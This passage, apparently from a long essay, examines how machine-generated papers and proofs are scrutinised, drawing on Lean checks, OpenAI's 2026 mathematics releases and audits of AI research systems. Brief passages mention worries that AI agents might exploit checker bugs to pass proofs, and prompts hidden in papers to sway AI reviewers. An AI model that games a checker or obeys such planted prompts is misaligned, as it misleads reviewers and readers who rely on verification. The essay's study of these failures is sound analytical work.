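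This is an extreme case, since a careful researcher would be suspicious of a result far above the other 99. But such bugs can be hard to see. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) points out that AI-written code can run without problems while carrying out the wrong algorithm. The error explanation predicts that the most celebrated machine-generated results will contain more mistakes than ordinary output from the same system. Inspecting all of the output equally closely could test this.

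Enforcement may be weakest outside journals. A result on a company's website or in a code repository may have no editor to receive complaints or retract it. No errors would then be recorded, however many mistakes readers noticed. Retractions of machine-generated research would come mostly from journals, even if most of the errors were elsewhere.

Hahnel (2026) reports in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* that arXiv has accepted at most two new submissions per person each month since 1 October 2026. This limits what comes in but does not help anyone correct papers already posted.

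Saunders argues that authors used to be the first people to answer for a claim, partly because they had spent months on it and knew its weak points. Someone who typed a short prompt may not know those weak points, so even an editor may have nobody useful to question. A retraction of an obscure paper may also reach few of the people who relied on it, since Memon and colleagues found that highly cited papers get more online attention during their retractions.

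### The argument that checking follows use

The best defence of unplanned scrutiny is that people check the results they want to use, so they tend to find the errors that would do the most harm. A mistake in a paper that nobody uses matters much less.

Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, tested a version of this argument by simulating a scientific community. The simulated scientists run 100 experiments, and about nine of the hypotheses they test are true. In one version, they repeat every positive result before publishing it. In the other, they publish immediately, and the community repeats only the results it finds interesting, roughly those in the top tenth by citations. The community discovers about the same number of true, interesting effects either way, but repeating every positive result before publication takes about ten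 more experiments.

If 9 of 100 tested hypotheses are true, experiments with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate give an average of 0.8 × 9 + 0.05 × 91 = 11.75 positive results. Repeating all of them takes about 12 experiments, while repeating only the tenth that people find interesting takes about one. If machines produced 100 times as many results and people found the same share interesting, repeating only those would avoid 100 times as many experiments.

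The drawback is that 4.55 of the 11.75 published results (39%) are false, and nobody tests most of them. Lewandowsky and Oberauer therefore add the condition that journals publish unrepeated results as provisional, with an embargo of perhaps a year on citing them or covering them in the media, and publicly withdraw any that fail a replication. Hahnel takes a similar view of AI-assisted work. He does not think more publishing is bad in itself, but he wants each contribution's status to be visible and wants AI to help authors check their work before they ask others to.

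A simple formula shows how use could limit the damage from an error. Suppose each person who uses a flawed result has a chance *c* of exposing the flaw, and that people stop using the result once somebody has exposed it. If up to *n* people would use it, the average number who do so is

**[1 − (1 − c)ⁿ] / c**

The expected number of people misled can never exceed 1/*c*, however popular the result is. If *c* is 2%, an obscure result with three potential users misleads about three people, while a famous one with 1,000 misleads about 50.

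Interviews with scientists support the idea that they check work when they use it. *Self-correction in science* (Peterson and Panofsky, 2021) draws on interviews with 60 of the researchers who screen submissions for the journal *Science*. These researchers rarely repeated an experiment just to test it, but often repeated parts of one they wanted to build on. One physicist thought Jan Hendrik Schön was bound to be caught because "you cannot survive when the whole world is trying to reproduce you".

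But the interviews also show how a laboratory's failure to get a published finding to work can stay private. An endocrinologist said that about half of the findings his laboratory tried to use did not work well enough to pursue. He dropped them without concluding that they were wrong, since his own team might have made the mistake. This saved his laboratory effort but did not warn other laboratories. Repeating an experiment was more conclusive in fields with standard equipment and methods, such as parts of physics, than in cell biology.

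### When users do not read

The argument assumes that people who use a result read it closely enough to have some chance of noticing a flaw. Simkin and Roychowdhury tested part of this assumption in *Read before you cite!* by studying misprints in references. Among about 4,300 citations of one famous physics paper, they found 196 misprinted references but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. People who repeat a misprint have probably copied the reference from another paper. The researchers estimated that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

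The estimate may be too low, because a scientist can read a paper and later copy its reference from elsewhere. Many citations are also passing mentions that do not depend on the result. But if only a fifth of users read a paper, *c* falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the limit on the number of people misled rises from 50 to 250. If none read it, there is no limit, and all 1,000 potential users build on the mistake.

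A gap in a proof can go unnoticed for years even when many experts use the result. Gusev and Bernal Neira give the example of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a theorem in quantum information theory published in 2010. Researchers used it widely, but nobody found the gap in its proof until 13 years after publication.

Machines can now use results that no person has read. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built *AgentRxiv*, a preprint server for AI agents. In one experiment, an automated system wrote 40 papers, one after another, about ways to improve a language model's performance on mathematics problems. For each new paper, it consulted five earlier agent-written papers and five from arXiv. The model's accuracy on the test problems rose from 70.2% to 78.2%.

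People did not have to read the papers for this to work, because a useless idea would not have raised the test score. But a score cannot show whether a paper's explanation is right, or whether the method works as well elsewhere. The best method improved results on other tests by an average of 3.3%, compared with 11.4% on the original problems, so some of the gain may have been specific to those problems.

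Mistakes can also accumulate as results build on one another. Nee and colleagues use the term "credibility debt" for checking that producers skip and leave to later users. Suppose 2% of results are wrong, errors are independent, and one wrong input invalidates a new result. A result that relies on ten unchecked ones then has an 18% chance of being invalidated, and one that relies on 50 has a 64% chance.

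However, machines could check the research they use more carefully than people do. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that people rarely rerun published calculations because it takes days or weeks, whereas agents can do it with much less effort. To make rerunning easier, *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing ordinary papers with packages that contain the code, the raw outputs and a record of failed attempts. In tests, the packages raised agents' success in reproducing results from 57.4% to 64.4%.

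If agents rerun every result they rely on, the results used most will still be checked most, even though no person reads them. But rerunning code that implements the wrong algorithm will normally give the same wrong answer. An agent that does find a mistake must also report it where other agents will look. Otherwise, known mistakes will go unreported, as in the endocrinologist's case, but on a much larger scale.

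### Differences from human research

Many mistakes by the same model may share a cause, which could make them much easier to find. In the example with 100,000 papers, suppose the 2,000 errors come from 20 faults in the model, each affecting 100 papers. Readers study 5% of all papers and notice half of the errors in them. If they choose papers from across the literature, the chance of missing a given fault in all 100 papers is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%, so they would discover about 18 of the 20 faults. If someone then searched for every paper with those faults, journals could retract more than 1,800 papers instead of 50. In Hindawi's clean-up, staff similarly found papers in bulk by looking for signs that linked them.

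This estimate assumes that each reader has an independent chance of noticing the fault. If half of the faults are of a kind no reader notices, about 1,000 will remain however many people read the papers. The search also requires a record of which model produced each paper. Many journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but Nee and colleagues cite a study of 5,114 journals in which signs of AI writing followed similar trends whether or not a journal had an AI policy.

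Common causes are also a problem when AI systems review one another. If nine reviewers each missed 40% of errors independently, only about 0.03% of errors would get past all of them. But Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Two independent reviewers would let 16% through. Using models from different companies helps but does not solve the problem.

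Formal proofs are a clearer exception to the pattern. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its language, as strictly for an obscure theorem as for a famous one. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but could not certify it, and a computer later did.

A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. If a definition accidentally excludes all the difficult cases, the proof can be valid even though the claim is unsupported. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so the same number of readers could check many more results. Formal checking cannot establish whether a theory's assumptions fit the physical world, or replace a laboratory experiment.

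For other research, automated checks may be cheap enough to cover everything. At the price of Bianchi and colleagues' checker, scanning 100,000 papers would cost less than $50,000. Suppose a scan flags 60% of the seriously wrong papers and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 6,100 papers, 1,200 of them seriously wrong, and readers could choose from these instead of choosing by fame. If they spent all their time on 5,000 of the flagged papers and still noticed only half of the errors, they would find about 490, compared with 50 without the scan.

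People disagree about how far to rely on AI to check research. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) argues that the tools used to generate papers must also help evaluate them, and describes a case in which AI found subtle flaws in an advanced cryptography proof. Ananya (2026) is more sceptical in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) warns of a feedback loop in which AI reviews AI-generated papers, and cites a finding that AI had written 21% of the reviews for one major conference. It adds that unreliable papers can contaminate the data used to train later models.

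A checker may also become less informative as authors start to use it. If they run it before publication and fix what it finds, papers will contain fewer errors, but most of the remaining ones will be errors it cannot detect. Running it again on the published papers will then make the literature look cleaner than it is.

Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest measuring what automated reviewers miss. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers had accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the check whenever the models changed. In the example with 100,000 papers and no automated checks, experts who closely read 1,000 randomly chosen papers would find about ten errors. That count is small and therefore uncertain, but it would be enough to show that the true error rate was far above the recorded 0.05%.

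## How machine-generated papers and proofs have been checked so far

In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI released hundreds of less famous results in a single day. We can compare how closely people examined the two groups.

### The most famous proofs

A committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, began examining OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists before the public could see it. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that it is mathematically well defined. The committee started with the version in Lean and left a 1,147-page text for later, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

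*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 25 November 2026) reports a committee's check of OpenAI's formal proof. A computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, so the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the proof relies on.

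Some mathematicians objected that the committee was keeping the proof from other readers. An advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study argued that everyone should have the same access, and that there was no scientific reason to wait once the Lean version was complete (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is worthwhile, because readers then receive a proof with an account of what it does and does not establish. But it wants physicists to settle such a policy in an open discussion, and it will not delay anything until they have. It therefore released the rest of OpenAI's material at once, marked as unassessed.

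*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Lean users rushed to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, when it appeared in November. They used a checking program that Breitner, a programmer, had just written and that has itself been formally proved correct. For an earlier result, on the 80-year-old unit distance conjecture in geometry, OpenAI published comments from several experts with its announcement, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

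OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, also got close attention. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published claim was narrower than the announcement had suggested.

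### What a computer check settles

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in the code, unless the checking software has a bug. AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and Breitner describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small component that checks every proof, and in other checkers. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several independent checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. At least 36 checkers now exist. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner has not seen an agent do so without being told to.

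People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what the paper claims, as the Yang–Mills committee did. They also have to check what the code assumes. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), which AI agents mostly wrote, has Lean proofs for every step of its own argument. But the code assumes most of the earlier results that the paper cites, so a mistake in one of them could undermine a conclusion that Lean has accepted.

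A valid Lean proof does not show that the accompanying explanation is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a user who gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of a true theorem and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof that used a different argument. Someone who saw only that the Lean code had passed might conclude that the original reasoning was sound and reuse the faulty step elsewhere.

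Leonardo de Moura, who co-founded the organisation that develops Lean, is less concerned about such differences as long as the theorem holds. *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* (Cole, 2026) reports that he does consider mistakes in stating the problem serious. Readers who only need the theorem can ignore a bad explanation, but those who hope to learn a new method need a good one.

A computer check also does not establish who deserves credit or whether a result is important. In both the Yang–Mills and Navier–Stokes cases, people raised questions about credit. A less famous proof could have the same problem with credit without anyone looking for it.

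### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. About 42% had a complete Lean proof. According to the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues".

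Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of these papers a mathematician has read in full. The number with known problems is only a minimum for the number somebody has examined. OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that had needed repairs by 10 October, and they consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Together these make up 2.4% of the papers, after only four days.

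None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. This is weaker evidence for formal checking than three independent errors would be, because one paper contained a sign error and the other two used a construction that depended on it. More than half of the papers had no Lean proof, so a single random error would probably have fallen in one of those anyway. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is that Lean would have rejected the faulty step.

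The proof that no algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions also relies on two other new results in the release. No one had confirmed either result by 10 October, and a fatal error in either would leave the proof's conclusion unsupported.

The way OpenAI chose the papers also matters, because a low error rate per attempt does not guarantee a low error rate among published results. Suppose the model wrongly marks as solved 1% of the problems it cannot solve, and nobody catches these mistakes before publication. From 4,000 problems, it would produce about 335 real solutions and 37 false ones, so about 10% of the published results would be wrong. The 1% is only an example, and a Lean proof of the right theorem would expose such a mistake.

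### Whether the code matches the papers

Mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined the Lean code that came with the release. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he explains that AI-generated code needs several tests before a reader can rely on it, and that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's papers. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer quoted, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

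One example is a paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The paper claims to prove the whole conjecture, but the headline theorem in the code corresponds to a corollary, which Buzzard still considers impressive. He points out that OpenAI never said the code covered every main theorem. It seems to him that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete. The 38 papers are therefore not known to be wrong, but a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily trust it more than was justified.

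A group at ETH Zurich led by Martin Vechev later compared papers with their code for proofs from the companies OpenAI and Axiom Math and for 29 other AI-assisted proofs. Cole reports that much of the code did not match the claims in the papers, and in several cases it used a different method from the one described. Vechev said there are too few experts to check these proofs, which are also very hard to read because no person wrote them.

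His group has built HumanLean, a system that produces more readable formal proofs. Human reviewers found no mismatches in nine papers it had formalised. That is encouraging but not much evidence, because if 13% of the papers it formalised had mismatches, there would still be a 29% chance of finding none in nine.

AI can also help with the comparison. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that takes each definition and theorem in a paper, retrieves a short list of candidates from the code and uses a language model to judge whether any of them has the same meaning. This could direct readers to the most likely mismatches. But the language model makes this judgement, not Lean's kernel, so it could make the same mistake as the model that wrote the proof.

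A thorough review of all 372 problems by people would take 155 person-years if five experts each spent a month on every problem. Most of the results probably need less attention than a proof about Yang–Mills theory, and the committee's members may not have worked on it full-time, but even a tenth of that effort would occupy 15 people for a year.

A check can save time by covering less than the whole proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined ten results that OpenAI had published in August, and its records listed no unproved steps in any of their main formal theorems. The audit looked at the evidence for each proof without reconstructing every line, and it distinguishes arguments that somebody has reconstructed from those that rest on earlier literature. Readers need to know which kind of check a result has had, because a favourable report can otherwise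 suggest that someone has verified everything.

Formalising more results quickly would not remove the shortage of readers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI, but warn that a rushed effort would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage.

OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. This funding could bring many more readers to the most important papers, while the rest would be read about as much as before.

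### Rationing reviewers' time

Conferences have begun to limit what they ask reviewers to read. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 17 October included news that computer science conferences were capping submissions. One of them, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows each author at most five submissions for its 2027 edition. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

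The two previous editions each drew about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. If total reviewing time does not increase, each paper will get about half as much as before. We cannot tell how many submissions there would have been without the new rules, or how much of the increase came from AI.

A cap limits how many papers one person can submit, but not how many are submitted in total. Making authors' names public puts their reputations at risk if they submit bad work, but it may also make reviewers more inclined to trust well-known authors. The video takes some effort to make and may reveal that an author does not understand the proof. This partly addresses the worry that nobody can be questioned about a machine-produced result, though a clear explanation does not establish that the proof is right.

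Authors can also say which parts they have checked. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* reports that its author chose the research questions, read the main text in full, reviewed the proofs in the appendix and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. AI agents found the proofs, wrote the code and reviewed one another's work. A reviewer can then spend time on the parts that no person has looked at closely.

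### Formulaic papers and invented references

In the empirical sciences, people have often noticed machine-assisted work because it follows a pattern, rather than because readers found a mistake in a famous paper. For example, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition using NHANES, a large public survey of Americans' health and nutrition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 from January to 9 October 2024.

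Papers that report a link between two variables in a public dataset are easy to produce with AI, since anyone can get the data and the same analysis works for almost any pair. They can mislead even if every calculation is correct. If researchers test 1,000 pairs of unrelated variables at the usual 5% significance level, they will find about 50 links by chance, and each can become a paper. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for this problem in 28 papers on depression, only 13 of the links remained significant.

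A reviewer who sees one of these papers does not see the hundreds of other tests, so the problem is hard to detect without looking at the whole group. The papers also appeared in many different journals, so any single editor was less likely to notice the pattern. Suchak and colleagues could not show that AI had written any particular paper. They inferred its role from the papers' repetitive format and the sudden growth in their number, some of which may be due to paper mills.

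Invented references are easier to recognise in a single work. In 2025 a reader told Retraction Watch about suspicious references in a machine-learning textbook from Springer Nature. The site checked 18 of the book's 46 references and found that two-thirds of those either did not exist or had substantial errors. Springer Nature later retracted the book. One reader's suspicion was enough to expose a book that was not prominent, though its publisher was. Invented references suggest that an author used AI carelessly, but they do not show how much of the text a machine wrote.

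Software can search for the same defect in every paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* used it to audit 2.5 million papers, almost all of which must have been much less conspicuous than a new proof of a famous conjecture.

Hallucinated references may not remain a sign of careless AI use. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for 28 November carried the headline that they may be a thing of the past. If so, careless papers will become harder to identify, even if their data and reasoning are no better. The site also reported in November that prompts asking AI reviewers for a good review had appeared in published papers. A journal that relies on AI to read its submissions could therefore approve a paper because of such a prompt rather than its quality.

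### Papers by autonomous research systems

A few researchers have measured error rates in work by systems that carry out most of a research project on their own. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) tested a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Coding errors caused 42% of its experiments to fail. Some of its papers contained invented numbers, and others had missing figures or placeholder text.

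A more capable system did better in its developer's own test. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) asked independent scientists to assess statements from the system's research reports. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but only about 58% of those that interpreted or combined findings.

These figures measure different things, so they cannot be ranked. A failed experiment is usually obvious and may never appear in a paper, whereas a wrong interpretation can look convincing. The Sakana system dates from 2024 and Kosmos from 2025, and models available in late 2026 are much more capable.

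Neither figure can be compared with a retraction rate, because many inaccurate statements would not justify retraction. But these audits have an advantage over most of the evidence on human research, because the inspectors checked the work without waiting for a reader to complain.

### Which predictions the cases fit

The mathematical cases fit the explanation that scrutiny follows attention fairly well. Five experts read the Yang–Mills proof, and many people wanted to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody knows how many readers most of the October papers have had. The main exception is Buzzard's and Vechev's reviews, which depended more on whether a result came with code than on how famous it was.

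The cases do not test the error explanation, because no committee like the one that found an inadequate formal theorem and poor attribution in the very famous Yang–Mills result has examined the less famous results. Mathematicians could start by closely reading a random sample of the October papers that have no Lean proof. If they read 60 and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all such papers contain a serious error that a close reading would catch.

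OpenAI's withdrawals count against the prediction that enforcement would be weakest outside journals. The company removed three papers from a code repository in less than a day, while journals in Steen and colleagues' study took almost three years on average to retract a paper. But OpenAI had just publicly announced the papers, which gave it a strong reason to act quickly. A little-known author who posted a faulty AI-written paper on a personal website would face much less pressure.

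There is stronger evidence that machine-generated errors can be found in groups. One sign error led to three withdrawals, and a search for one type of analysis found hundreds of similar NHANES papers. But in both cases, somebody first had to recognise the initial mistake or the common format.

These cases are all highly selected. OpenAI published results on fewer than one in ten of the problems it gave its model, and announced the most famous ones separately. Critics of empirical papers found those with invented references or a repetitive design, which are the easiest to recognise. A plausible paper with a wrong analysis, real references and no mention of AI would probably not appear in any of these counts.
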